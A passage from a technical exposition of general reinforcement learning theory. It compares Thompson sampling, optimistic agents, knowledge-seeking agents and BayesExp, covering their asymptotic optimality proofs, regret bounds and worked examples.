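The two strict inequalities switch between $\mu$ and $\rho$, each adding $3\beta$ to the bound, and the middle one holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The agent's policy is therefore within $6\beta$ of the optimum. All these conditions hold together with probability at least $1 - 6\delta$. Since $\beta$ and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, the gap goes to zero in probability, which is equivalent to optimality in mean.

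The same argument fails for AIXI at the fourth step. AIXI may follow the optimal policy for $\mu$ with probability zero, in which case agreement about AIXI's own policy does not imply agreement about the optimal policy.

The agent only has to reach a point where the environments it might draw are indistinguishable from $\mu$ under one another's optimal policies, so it doesn't have to identify $\mu$. The proof doesn't establish when this happens, because $w_{\min}$ and the step at which the posterior settles depend on the environment and on chance. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are likely impossible for classes this large.

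### Excursions that never end

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues show this with a class of deterministic environments $\nu_\infty, \nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ and geometric discounting.

In $\nu_\infty$, the agent starts in a state where action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves it there. Action $\alpha$ gives no reward and takes it to a second state. From there, $\beta$ returns it to the start without reward, while another $\alpha$ takes it to a third state, from which it needs one more unrewarded step to return to the start. The environment $\nu_k$ is the same, except that from step $k$ on, two $\alpha$s in a row lead to a state that gives a reward of 1.

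Suppose that $\nu_\infty$ is the true environment, where the best policy is always to play $\beta$. Before step $k$, nothing distinguishes $\nu_k$ from $\nu_\infty$, so $\nu_k$ keeps at least its prior weight. The agent therefore eventually draws one of the $\nu_k$ and, once it reaches step $k$, plays $\alpha$ twice. An excursion at step $t$ rules out every $\nu_k$ with $k \leq t$, but infinitely many others remain, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many excursions.

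The loss is visible in the halfway state. Turning back there earns nothing now and 1/2 at every later step, which has a value of $\gamma/2$. But the agent is still following its draw, and every draw that sent it this far also tells it to play $\alpha$ again, which is worth at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - \gamma^2}{2},$$

or 0.045 for $\gamma = 0.9$. A gap of this size recurs forever, so it doesn't go to zero with probability 1.

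It does go to zero in mean, because the excursions become rare. Suppose $\nu_\infty$ has prior weight 1/2 and each $\nu_k$ has prior weight $1/(2k(k+1))$. After an excursion at step $t$, the $\nu_k$ not yet refuted have a total posterior weight of $1/(t+2)$. So after an excursion at step 1,000, at most about one draw in a thousand leads to another.

Leike and colleagues expect, but did not prove, that Thompson sampling would be strongly optimal if the agent drew an environment at every step, under strong assumptions about discounting. In the halfway state, such an agent would usually draw $\nu_\infty$ and turn back, so its expected loss there would shrink along with the weight of the other environments. Leike adds that drawing at every step is very inefficient in practice.

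### Regret in recoverable environments

Regret is how much less total undiscounted reward an agent gets in its first $m$ steps than the best policy for the true environment would. It is sublinear if the average loss per step, regret divided by $m$, goes to zero as $m$ grows.

No agent achieves this in every environment. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the first action decides everything, the agent can't know which action leads into the trap. If it goes left with probability $q$, its expected regret is $qm$ in one of the two possible worlds and $(1-q)m$ in the other, so it is at least $m/2$ in one of them.

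Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_\pi \Big| \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \Big| \to 0.$$

In a recoverable environment, the difference between two agents' expected value at step $t$ vanishes as $t$ grows. Both agents act optimally from step $t$ on, but before then one acted optimally and the other followed the worst possible policy.

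The theorem also requires the discount weights to be positive and never increase, with an effective horizon that grows more slowly than $t$. Under these conditions, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment, so Thompson sampling does too.

Each condition on the weights prevents a particular failure. If a step has zero weight, losses at that step don't affect the agent's objective. If the weights oscillate, the agent may take its losses at the steps with the lowest weights. If the horizon grows in proportion to $t$, the agent may keep exploring for a fixed fraction of its time steps.

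The proof converts small losses in discounted value into small average losses. Suppose that from step $t_0$ on, the discounted advantage of the best policy over the agent's stays below $\varepsilon$. The total loss by step $m$ is then at most

$$t_0 + \varepsilon(m - t_0 + 1) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\, H_m(\varepsilon).$$

For $t_0 = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss over a million steps is at most about 19,945, or 2% of the maximum possible reward.

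Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very demanding. For example, suppose two rooms are joined by a corridor that takes ten unrewarded steps to cross. The reward per step is 1 in the good room and 0.4 in the bad room. An agent in the bad room with $\gamma = 0.9$ values the walk back at $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so it prefers to stay. It then receives 0.6 less at every step than it would in the good room, forever, although it acts optimally by its own discounting and could always walk back. The two values in the definition differ by 0.6 at every step, so the environment isn't recoverable. To be recoverable under geometric discounting, an environment would have to allow faster recovery as time passes.

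With the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon grows roughly like $\sqrt{t}$, slowly enough for the theorem. Walking back now has a value of about 0.61 at step 100 and 0.95 at step 10,000, so the agent does it, and the value it loses by having strayed goes to zero. More generally, when the horizon grows without limit, an environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can always get from any state that matters to any other.

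The theorem holds in each recoverable environment separately but gives no rate. Rates are known for much smaller classes, such as Markov decision processes that restart in episodes, where the standard version of Thompson sampling draws a new process at the start of each episode. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this algorithm attains the minimax leading rate, which is the slowest growth of regret that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case, even when the prior correlates all the unknown rewards and transitions. However, Bayesian regret is averaged over the prior, so a bound on it does not rule out slow learning in particular hard processes, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) pursues the stricter aim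 of matching the best possible long-run rate for the specific process the agent faces.

### The price in Bayes-value

A Thompson sampling agent can do far worse than a Bayes-optimal agent in expectation under its own prior. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that has one safe arm, which pays $1 - \varepsilon$, and $n$ other arms. One of the other arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent doesn't know which one pays 1.

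Let $n = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, let the safe arm pay 0.95, and suppose every other arm is equally likely to be the good one. In each of the 20 possible environments, the best policy is to pull the arm that pays 1, so a sampling agent never chooses the safe arm. It tries the others until it finds the good one. If it draws afresh at every step, the good arm is equally likely to come up at any of the first 20 steps, and the agent's value is

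$$\frac{1}{20}\big(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{19}\big) \approx 0.44.$$

The algorithm as defined does much worse, because a wrong draw costs a full horizon of zeros.

| Strategy | Value at the first step |
|---|---|
| Always pull the safe arm | 0.95 |
| Search, with a new draw at every step | 0.44 |
| Search, with each draw held for 44 steps | 0.05 |

When is staying with the safe arm really Bayes-optimal? Each failed test raises the odds for the arms that are left, so a search that is worth starting is worth finishing. One therefore only has to compare a full search with no search. The safe arm is best when

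$$\varepsilon \leq 1 - \frac{1 - \gamma^n}{n(1-\gamma)}.$$

Leike and colleagues give a different condition for staying with the safe arm to be Bayes-optimal, $\varepsilon < (1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is sufficient for three or more unknown arms but appears to fail for two. With two arms, one failed test identifies the good arm, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a search is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$. If $\varepsilon = 0.07$, the safe arm gives 0.93 and the agent should search, but the published condition allows any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.091. This error doesn't affect their point, since with 20 arms staying is Bayes-optimal as long as the safe arm's reward is at least 0.44.

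Without discounting, the comparison depends on how long the agent runs. The Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.05 at every step forever. The sampling agent that draws at every step wastes 9.5 pulls on average and then gets 1 at every step, so its expected total loss is smaller after 190 steps. If each draw lasts 44 steps, the average waste rises to 418 steps, and the sampling agent's expected total loss is smaller only after 8,360 steps.

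The prior can also make the loss from exploration as small as one likes. In AIXI's class, the mixture $\xi$ is itself one of the environments, and the prior can give it a weight close to 1. Percepts never change this weight, because $\xi$ as an environment assigns them the same probability as the mixture does. The agent therefore draws $\xi$ nearly every time and acts like AIXI when it does. It is still asymptotically optimal in mean, but the exploration that makes it so may come extremely late.

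Thompson sampling also ignores actions whose only benefit is information. Suppose the bandit's safe arm is replaced with one that always gives a reward of 0 but displays the number of the good arm. Pulling it once and then switching to the good arm is worth 0.9, against 0.44 for the search. A sampling agent never pulls it, because the agent plans as if the environment it has drawn is the true one, and every environment it might draw already specifies the good arm. Leike and colleagues report that Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári found the same flaw in 2017 in linear bandits, where the most efficient way to explore can include actions that the agent is confident are not the best. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary bandits or in Markov decision processes with small tables of states, which they suggest is why theorists had overlooked it.

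### Thompson sampling in a small maze

Simulations also showed the drawback of holding on to a sampled environment. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared several universal agents in a 10 × 10 grid maze. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, and walking carried a penalty of 1 per step. The agents knew everything except where the dispenser was.

Thompson sampling did much worse than an approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent. In 50 runs of 200 steps, it never found the dispenser before step 50. Four unrewarded steps on a tile are enough to be more than 99% sure that the dispenser is elsewhere, but the agent acted on each sampled location for a whole planning horizon of 10 to 15 steps. Resampling sooner would have wasted less time, but the planner looked ahead only as far as the next resampling, so the agent would more often have sampled a location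 too distant to plan for. Aslanides remarks that the maze seems especially ill-suited to Thompson sampling.

The method still beat Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here explored by taking a random action 5% of the time. Q-learning rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. Thompson sampling also needs less computation than Bayes-optimal planning, because it plans in one environment instead of the whole mixture. According to Aslanides, this reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of environments in the class.

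These results cover only the first 200 steps, so they are little evidence for or against the theorem, which concerns the limit. The ranking of the agents is also uncertain, because in the same maze the approximate Bayes-optimal agent earned less reward than two agents that weren't seeking reward, and Aslanides found no convincing explanation.

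## Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent picks, from all the environments that still fit its history, the one where it could earn the most reward, whereas a Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random. The optimistic agent then follows the best policy for the environment it picked. If the rewards arrive as predicted, it is earning at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment. If they don't, it discards that environment and picks again.

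PAC-MDP algorithms for Markov decision processes already used optimism, treating rarely tried actions as very valuable. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) extended the idea to general environments. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) added sharper bounds, results for arbitrary countable classes and a defence of optimism as a form of rational choice.

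### A finite class of deterministic environments

Let $\mathcal{M}_t$ contain the environments that are consistent with the history at step $t$. At the start, and again after each refutation, the agent chooses a policy and an environment together:

$$(\pi^*, \nu^*) \in \arg\max_{\pi,\ \nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

It then follows $\pi^*$ until a percept contradicts $\nu^*$.

Sunehag and Hutter assume geometric discounting and a finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true environment $\mu$. They prove that the agent's gap is then exactly zero from some step onward. This is more than strong asymptotic optimality, which only requires the gap to approach zero. A Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee even in a class of two environments, as the safe-arm example showed.

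The proof is short. No percept ever contradicts $\mu$, so in a class of $m$ environments there are at most $m-1$ refutations. After the last one, $\nu^*$ correctly predicts everything the agent will see, so the agent's true value equals the optimal value of $\nu^*$. The agent chose $\nu^*$ because no other remaining environment, including $\mu$, had a higher optimal value. Therefore

$$V^{\pi^*}_\mu = V^*_{\nu^*} \geq V^*_\mu,$$

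and since no policy can beat $V^*_\mu$, the two sides are equal. The agent may still be wrong about actions it never takes. But if one of those actions led to something better in $\mu$, then $\mu$ would have had the higher optimal value and the agent would have chosen it.

The environment with the highest value, $\nu^*$, must keep the highest value until an observation refutes it, and geometric discounting ensures this. Suppose another consistent environment $\nu'$ had a higher value than $\nu^*$ at some later step. Both predicted the same rewards up to that step, so a policy that copied $\pi^*$ until then and switched to the best policy for $\nu'$ would have had a higher value in $\nu'$ from the start than $\pi^*$ had in $\nu^*$. The agent would then have picked $\nu'$ instead.

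### Three environments worked by hand

Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the agent choose between "stay", "press" and "dig". Staying pays 0.5 in all three environments.

| Environment | Press | Dig | Best policy | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$ | 0 | 0 for the first four digs in a row, then 1 | Dig | 0.656 |
| $\nu_2$ | 0.8 | 0 | Press | 0.8 |
| $\nu_3$ | 0 | 0 | Stay | 0.5 |

Suppose $\nu_3$ is true, which is the worst case for an optimist.

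1. At step 1, $\nu_2$ has the highest optimal value, so the agent presses. It gets 0 instead of 0.8 and discards $\nu_2$. This costs 0.5, the reward for staying.
2. At step 2, $\nu_1$ has the highest optimal value of the two that remain, so the agent digs. The first four zeros are what $\nu_1$ predicts. The fifth dig, at step 6, pays 0 instead of 1, and the agent discards $\nu_1$. This costs five steps and 2.5 units of reward.
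3. From step 7 on, only $\nu_3$ is left. The agent stays forever, which is optimal.

The gap is 0.234 at step 1, shrinks at each step and is zero from step 7 on. If $\nu_2$ is true instead, the first press gives a reward of 0.8, which rules out both other environments without losing any reward. If $\nu_1$ is true, the agent wastes one press before it starts digging.

### The bound on suboptimal steps

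An agent can follow a wrong environment for a long time before anything contradicts it, but most of that time does no harm. If the refutation is more than an effective horizon away, the agent will receive exactly the predicted rewards over that horizon, and they make up all but $\varepsilon$ of the predicted value. A gap above $\varepsilon$ is therefore possible only during the last effective horizon before a refutation. With values normalised as in earlier sections, the 2015 theorem of Sunehag and Hutter limits the number of steps with a gap above $\varepsilon$ to

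$$(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For three environments, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this allows 92 bad steps. The worked example had six.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, and in general no agent can do better. If exactly one of 1,000 buttons gives a reward and nothing indicates which, an agent may have to press 999 of them to find out.

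Many classes have more structure than that. Suppose instead that each of 20 buttons either works or doesn't, independently of the rest. There are $2^{20}$ possible environments, over a million, but 40 statements of the form "button 7 works" or "button 7 is dead" are enough to build them all. Sunehag and Hutter call such partial predictions laws. A single press that gives no reward refutes the law that this button works and rules out half of the environments. They prove that one can replace $|\mathcal{M}| - 1$ in the bound with the number of laws minus the smallest number needed to specify a complete environment. Here that is 40 − 20 = 20, so the bound falls from about 48 million steps to 921.

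### Stochastic environments

When payoffs are noisy, a wrong environment may never assign probability zero to what happens, so the agent needs another reason to discard it. Sunehag and Hutter fix a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1. The agent drops an environment when the probability that environment assigns to the percepts so far is at most $z$ times the highest probability assigned by any environment in the class. An environment can now stop being the most attractive without being refuted, so the agent chooses again at every step.

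For a finite class that contains the true environment, they prove that the gap goes to zero with probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$. The probability that a false environment assigns to the percepts, divided by the probability that the true one assigns, is a martingale that starts at 1. By Doob's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches $1/z$ is at most $z$. Summing over the false environments shows that the agent drops the true one with probability at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$. The false environments that are never dropped come to agree with the true one about the results of the agent's policy, so the highest optimal value among the remaining environments is then close to the value the agent gets.

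This is slightly weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, which requires probability 1. An agent that drops the true environment may do badly forever.

The noisy arm from the section on Bayes-optimal exploration shows the trade-off. A good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a bad arm with probability 0.2, while the safe arm gives 0.5. With $z = 0.01$, the optimist gives up on the unknown arm when the zeros outnumber the ones by four, because the record is then 256 times as probable if the arm is bad as if it is good. The optimist abandons a good arm with probability 1/256, compared with 1/16 for the Bayes-optimal agent, which gives up when the zeros are two ahead. If the arm is bad, however, the optimist usually needs about seven pulls to give up on it, roughly twice as many as the Bayes-optimal agent.

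Some infinite classes reduce to the finite case. The Markov decision processes with a given number of states form a compact class, so for any desired accuracy there is a finite sample of them such that every process in the class is close to one in the sample. The agent can run on that sample and come within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

### Axioms that permit optimism

Classical decision theory derives expected-value maximisation from axioms about bets, so an optimistic agent must violate at least one of them, and Sunehag and Hutter work out which. In their setting, an agent is about to see one of finitely many outcomes, and a bet assigns a gain or loss to each.

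| Strict rationality | Rational optimism |
|---|---|
| The agent is willing to accept or to reject each bet, and may be willing to do either | The agent either accepts or rejects each bet, never both |
| It is willing to accept a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the opposite bet | If it rejects a bet, it accepts the opposite one, but it may accept both |
| It is willing to accept any combination of bets that it would accept singly | It rejects any combination of bets that it would reject singly |
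| It accepts any bet that is certain to win | It rejects any bet that is certain to lose |

An agent that satisfies the strict axioms acts as if it had a single probability distribution and accepted bets with positive expected value. An agent that satisfies the optimistic axioms acts as if it had a set of distributions and accepted any bet with positive expected value under at least one of them. Economists have long studied agents with several priors, but usually cautious ones that judge each option by its worst case.

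The obvious objection is that an optimistic agent will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose it considers two distributions, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. It accepts a bet that wins 0.9 on heads and loses 1 on tails, because the expected gain is 0.14 if heads has probability 0.6. For the same reason, it accepts a bet that wins 0.9 on tails and loses 1 on heads. Together the two bets lose 0.1 whichever way the coin lands.

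Sunehag and Hutter answer that an agent acting in sequence does not take both bets at once, and that it may see an outcome only if it accepts the bet. It can then use what it learns early to get more reward later. A strictly rational agent that could plan its whole life would already count this benefit, so their argument is about agents that plan less far ahead than their designers would like. Their example is MC-AIXI-CTW, the practical approximation of AIXI. Its discount factor may imply a horizon of 100,000 steps, but its search stops at the end of the current game, so it ignores any reward that exploration would bring over the next thousand games.

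### What the optimist gives up

If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ of the three environments each have prior probability 0.1 and $\nu_3$ has 0.8, the Bayes-optimal agent stays forever and has value 0.5. The optimist presses, then digs if necessary, and its average value under this prior is 0.35. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, however, the optimist's expected total reward is 577, compared with 500 for the agent that stays. But a Bayes-optimal agent that planned for all 1,000 steps would also explore, and would do at least as well as the optimist.

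The loss can be larger. In Leike's bandit, a safe arm gives a reward of 0.95 and one of 20 other arms gives 1. The optimistic agent has value 0.44 there, compared with 0.95 for always pulling the safe arm. It does better than a Thompson sampling agent that keeps each sample for 44 steps, because it abandons a hypothesis after the first reward that contradicts it. Like that agent, it never pulls an arm whose only benefit is information.

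An optimistic agent doesn't investigate options that cannot be the best. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3, a second between 0.7 and 0.8, and a third between 0.2 and 0.85. The optimist takes the third because it has the highest possible return. A Bayesian with uniform beliefs over each range who cares only about this one choice takes the second, whose average return is 0.75, compared with 0.525 for the third. If the third is unavailable, the optimist takes the second, but an agent that explores wherever it is most uncertain may test the first, whose best case is worse than the second's worst case. Sunehag and Hutter therefore classify agents with separate phases of pure exploration as irrational, even by their relaxed axioms.

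An agent can also be optimistic over a few priors instead of over individual environments. Sunehag and Hutter suggest running AIXI with priors from several universal machines that seem natural and acting, at each step, on the prior with the highest optimal value. They prove that the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero with probability 1 under two conditions. First, every prior must give each event at least some fixed positive fraction of its true probability, which holds for any universal prior. Second, from some step on, the highest optimal value among the priors must be at least that of the true environment.

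The second condition can't hold in every computable environment. If it did, the agent would be a deterministic policy that is strongly optimal in all of them, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no such policy exists.

### When some environment always looks perfect

The theorems for finite classes rely on the agent eventually ruling out every environment that promises too much reward, which may never happen in an infinite class. Suppose "stay" gives a reward of 0.5 and "go" gives 0, but for every $k$ the class also contains an environment $\nu_k$ in which "go" gives 1 from step $k$ on. At step 1 the optimistic agent tries "go", gets 0 and discards $\nu_1$. At step 2, $\nu_2$ has an optimal value of 1, so the agent tries "go" again, and the same thing happens at every later step. The agent gets 0 forever, which is worse than AIXI would do in this environment if it stopped exploring.

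Sunehag and Hutter avoid this by giving the agent a finite working class that grows slowly. The designer lists the environments and sets a budget $N(t)$ that increases without limit. The agent adds the next environment on the list only if two conditions hold:

- The number of steps at which its working class has disagreed about the value of the chosen action is below $N(t)$.
- It has not yet introduced more than $N(t)$ environments.

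They prove that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal for any countable class of deterministic environments that contains the true one, provided $N(t)/t$ goes to zero. The proof covers only $\gamma = 0$, where the agent counts only the next reward. For larger $\gamma$, they argue that the result should still hold because each new environment can add at most about two horizons of bad steps, which is 92 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

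With $N(t) = \sqrt{t}$, the agent meets at most about 1,000 contradictions in its first million steps. But the environment in place 1,000 on the list can't enter before about step one million, and until the true environment enters, the agent's errors have no bound. A faster-growing budget brings the true environment in sooner but allows more errors afterwards. The order of the list thus plays much of the role that a prior plays in AIXI, and a bad order can delay good behaviour by any finite time.

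The reply therefore succeeds only for weak asymptotic optimality in deterministic environments. For countable stochastic classes, Sunehag and Hutter show that the agent eventually introduces every environment, under assumptions like those for several priors. They can't bound how long each new environment will cause disagreement, so they don't prove optimality, even on average.

An agent can also handle a large class of environments by following the simplest one that fits the data, as the minimum description length (MDL) agent in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* does. This agent doesn't pursue unlikely rewards, but it may get less reward than it could. In the two-lever example, if the environment where the right lever gives a reward of 0 is the simpler one, the agent pulls left forever. The survey's claim that the agent's model converges to the true environment therefore can't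 be true in general.

### Walking into traps

Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a door leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step forever. If the good outcome has a probability of 1%, a Bayes-optimal agent values the door at 0.01 and stays. An optimistic agent that considers the same two environments goes through immediately, and would do so at any probability above zero. If the door is a trap, the agent's gap is 0.5 at that step and zero afterwards, so the trap counts as only one error in the error bound.

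Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge the problem and note that an agent could achieve "subsequent optimality" by destroying itself. They reply that no agent can guarantee a good outcome when the environment may contain traps. That is true, but a Bayes-optimal agent with a sensible prior can still avoid traps it has reason to expect, while the optimistic agent ignores how probable the traps are.

Their more constructive proposal is to be pessimistic first. The agent rules out every action that leads to disaster in some environment it considers possible, then chooses optimistically among the rest. It therefore avoids the door even if the door is 99% likely to be good. In AIXI's class of environments, however, every action leads to disaster in some environment that fits the history, so the agent would rule out every action.

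Optimism over a few priors is a compromise. If one prior gives the good outcome a probability of 1% and another gives it 10%, the door is worth at most 0.1 and the agent stays. But if the door is good, the agent never learns that it is. The convergence theorem no longer applies, because neither prior's optimal value is close to the true optimum of 1.

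## Agents that explore to gain information

Thompson sampling agents and optimistic agents plan as if a single environment were the true one, so they never take an action just to learn something. Other agents estimate how much each plan would teach them and explore where that estimate is high. The usual measure is information gain, the expected change in the agent's posterior. *Exploration Potential* (2016) lists it among the more sophisticated alternatives to random actions, which work badly when rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent that moves at random takes far too long to find the first reward.

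### Measuring what an observation teaches

Suppose the agent has the history $h$ and then experiences the further steps $h'$. The information it gains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new posterior and its old one:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid hh') \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

This is zero if the weights stay the same and positive if they change. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Before acting, the agent can calculate a plan's expected information gain by averaging this quantity over everything that might happen, using the probabilities from its mixture.

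In the example where the unknown arm is good with probability 0.05, a single pull reveals whether it is good. With probability 0.05 the reward is 1, and the weight of the good-arm hypothesis rises from 0.05 to 1, a gain of $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. With probability 0.95 the reward is 0, and the weight of the bad-arm hypothesis rises from 0.95 to 1, a gain of only 0.074 bits. The expected gain is 0.286 bits. If the arm were equally likely to be good or bad, either result would give exactly one bit. The safe arm gives no information, so an agent that maximizes expected information gain pulls the unknown arm, even though the Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ never would.

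The expected information gain of a policy $\pi$ can also be written as

$$V^{\mathrm{IG}}(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi),$$

where $\nu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ are the distributions that the environment and the mixture predict when $\pi$ chooses the actions. A plan is therefore informative to the extent that the candidate environments disagree about its results.

Leike defines information gain slightly differently, as the fall in the posterior's entropy, which measures the agent's uncertainty. The two definitions agree on average but can differ for a single result. Suppose the unknown arm is noisy, giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the agent starts out 20% sure that it is good. A reward of 1 raises this to 50%, so the agent becomes less certain and the posterior's entropy rises by 0.28 bits, while the KL definition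 gives a gain of 0.32 bits. Averaged over both possible rewards, either definition gives a gain of 0.18 bits.

Information gain differs from the value of information, which counts only what helps the agent earn more reward later. If 1,000 sealed boxes each contain a red or a blue ball with equal probability, and the colours never affect any reward, then opening a box gives one bit of information that has no value. An agent that seeks information still has a reason to open every box, even though a Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to open any.

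### Agents that seek only knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau proposed in 2011 has no rewards, so it doesn't need a teacher to provide them. Its goal is to explore its world completely, and Orseau proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal at this for a class of horizon functions. The original design suits deterministic environments. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extends the idea to noisy ones, with an agent that uses the same mixture and planning as AIXI but maximises expected information gain instead of expected reward.

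Unlike AIXI, this agent is guaranteed to learn off-policy prediction, which means predicting the results even of actions it doesn't take. This is because its expected total information gain can't exceed the entropy of its prior, which is about 10 bits if it starts with 1,000 equally likely environments. If the mixture kept making wrong predictions about some plan, following that plan would keep yielding information. The agent always picks the most informative plan available, so it would keep gaining at least as much, and its expected total gain would eventually exceed the limit.

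The formula for $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ makes this precise. The true environment $\mu$ contributes one of the terms in the sum, and no term is negative, so for every plan $\pi$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi) \leq \frac{V^{\mathrm{IG}}(\pi)}{w(\mu \mid h)}.$$

Suppose $\mu$ has a weight of 0.1 and even the best plan has an expected information gain of only 0.001 bits. The divergence between $\mu$ and the mixture is then at most 0.01 bits for every plan, and by Pinsker's inequality the mixture's probability for any event is within 0.06 of the true one. If the class is infinite, the prior may have infinite entropy, so the total expected information gain may be infinite too. Leike notes that discounting or a prior with finite entropy keeps the total finite.

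In the two-lever example, where AIXI may pull the left lever forever, the agent assigns a 10% probability to the right lever paying 1. Pulling the right lever gives an expected 0.47 bits of information and pulling the left gives none, so the knowledge-seeking agent pulls the right lever. It then has nothing left to learn about this world and has no preference between the levers, even though one pays twice as much as the other.

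Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that seeks information has a reason to avoid these traps, because it can learn nothing more in a place where nothing new ever happens.

### Chasing noise

Orseau's earlier agents wanted percepts that their mixture considered improbable. One version, the Shannon agent, receives a utility of $-\log \xi$ for each percept, so its expected utility is the entropy of what it is about to see. Another, the Square agent, receives $-\xi$. In a deterministic world this works, since a percept can only be uncertain if the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. In a noisy world, a percept can also be uncertain because the environment itself is random:

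$$\text{entropy of the next percept} = \text{expected information gain} + \text{average noise}.$$

The average noise is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the environment, averaged over its current beliefs. The table below applies this to four actions, with both unknown arms at even odds.

| Action | Entropy (bits) | Noise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the safe arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
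| Pull an unknown arm that always pays 1 or always pays 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull an unknown arm that pays 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Watch a screen that shows one of eight symbols at random | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that maximises entropy watches the screen forever, because the next symbol is just as unpredictable after a million steps. The agent of Orseau and colleagues ignores the screen and pulls the first unknown arm, after which it has nothing more to learn from that arm.

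Leike describes another failure of the Shannon agent, which arises because environments in AIXI's class can end. Suppose one action would produce a percept that identifies the environment, but there is a 90% chance that the environment ends first. A second action would produce an uninformative percept, with a 50% chance that the environment ends first. The Shannon formula leaves out the chance of the environment ending and gives the first action 0.43 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent takes the second action and learns nothing.

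### BayesExp

A pure knowledge-seeker learns what it needs to earn reward but doesn't try to earn it. Switching once to AIXI's policy doesn't solve this, because the agent can't tell when to switch. In *Theory of general reinforcement learning* (2013), Lattimore addressed this with an agent called BayesExp, which switches back and forth between exploring and following AIXI's policy. It decides whether to explore based on how much information is still available, which it can calculate from its own beliefs.

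BayesExp has a sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that shrinks to zero. It repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve within the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$.
2. If this is more than $\varepsilon_t$, follow the most informative policy for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Otherwise, take one Bayes-optimal action.

In the safe-arm example with $p = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$, the agent expects to gain 0.286 bits of information from the unknown arm. The threshold $\varepsilon_t$ is higher than that until step 149, so the agent pulls the safe arm 148 times. It then explores for 12 steps, pulling the unknown arm at least once. If the unknown arm is good, the agent keeps pulling it forever. If it is bad, the agent loses at most 6 units of reward, and probably less, since after one pull it has no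 reason to prefer that arm.

The prior still affects how long this takes. If the arm were good with probability 1/1,000, the expected information from trying it would be only 0.011 bits, and BayesExp would still try it, but not until around step 59 million. BayesExp also eventually tries "go" in Orseau's counterexample, where that action becomes valuable after AIXI has stopped trying it. The environment in which "go" has become valuable keeps its weight as long as the agent stays, so the expected information from "go" remains small but constant, and the threshold eventually falls below it.

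BayesExp also explores more efficiently than the burst-exploring agent, which finds the right sequence of actions only by chance. If a lock opens after 11 "downs" in a row, BayesExp plans all 11, provided it assigns the lock a high enough probability. It would also use the lever that gives no reward but displays the number of the good arm. When each of 20 arms is equally likely to be the good one, the display gives 4.32 bits of information, while trying an arm gives 0.286 bits on average.

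### The condition on BayesExp's horizon

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, including stochastic environments, that contains the true one. The theorem requires that the horizon never shrinks and that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. If the horizon itself grows more slowly than $t$ for every fixed $\varepsilon$, one can choose thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that fall slowly enough to meet this growth condition.

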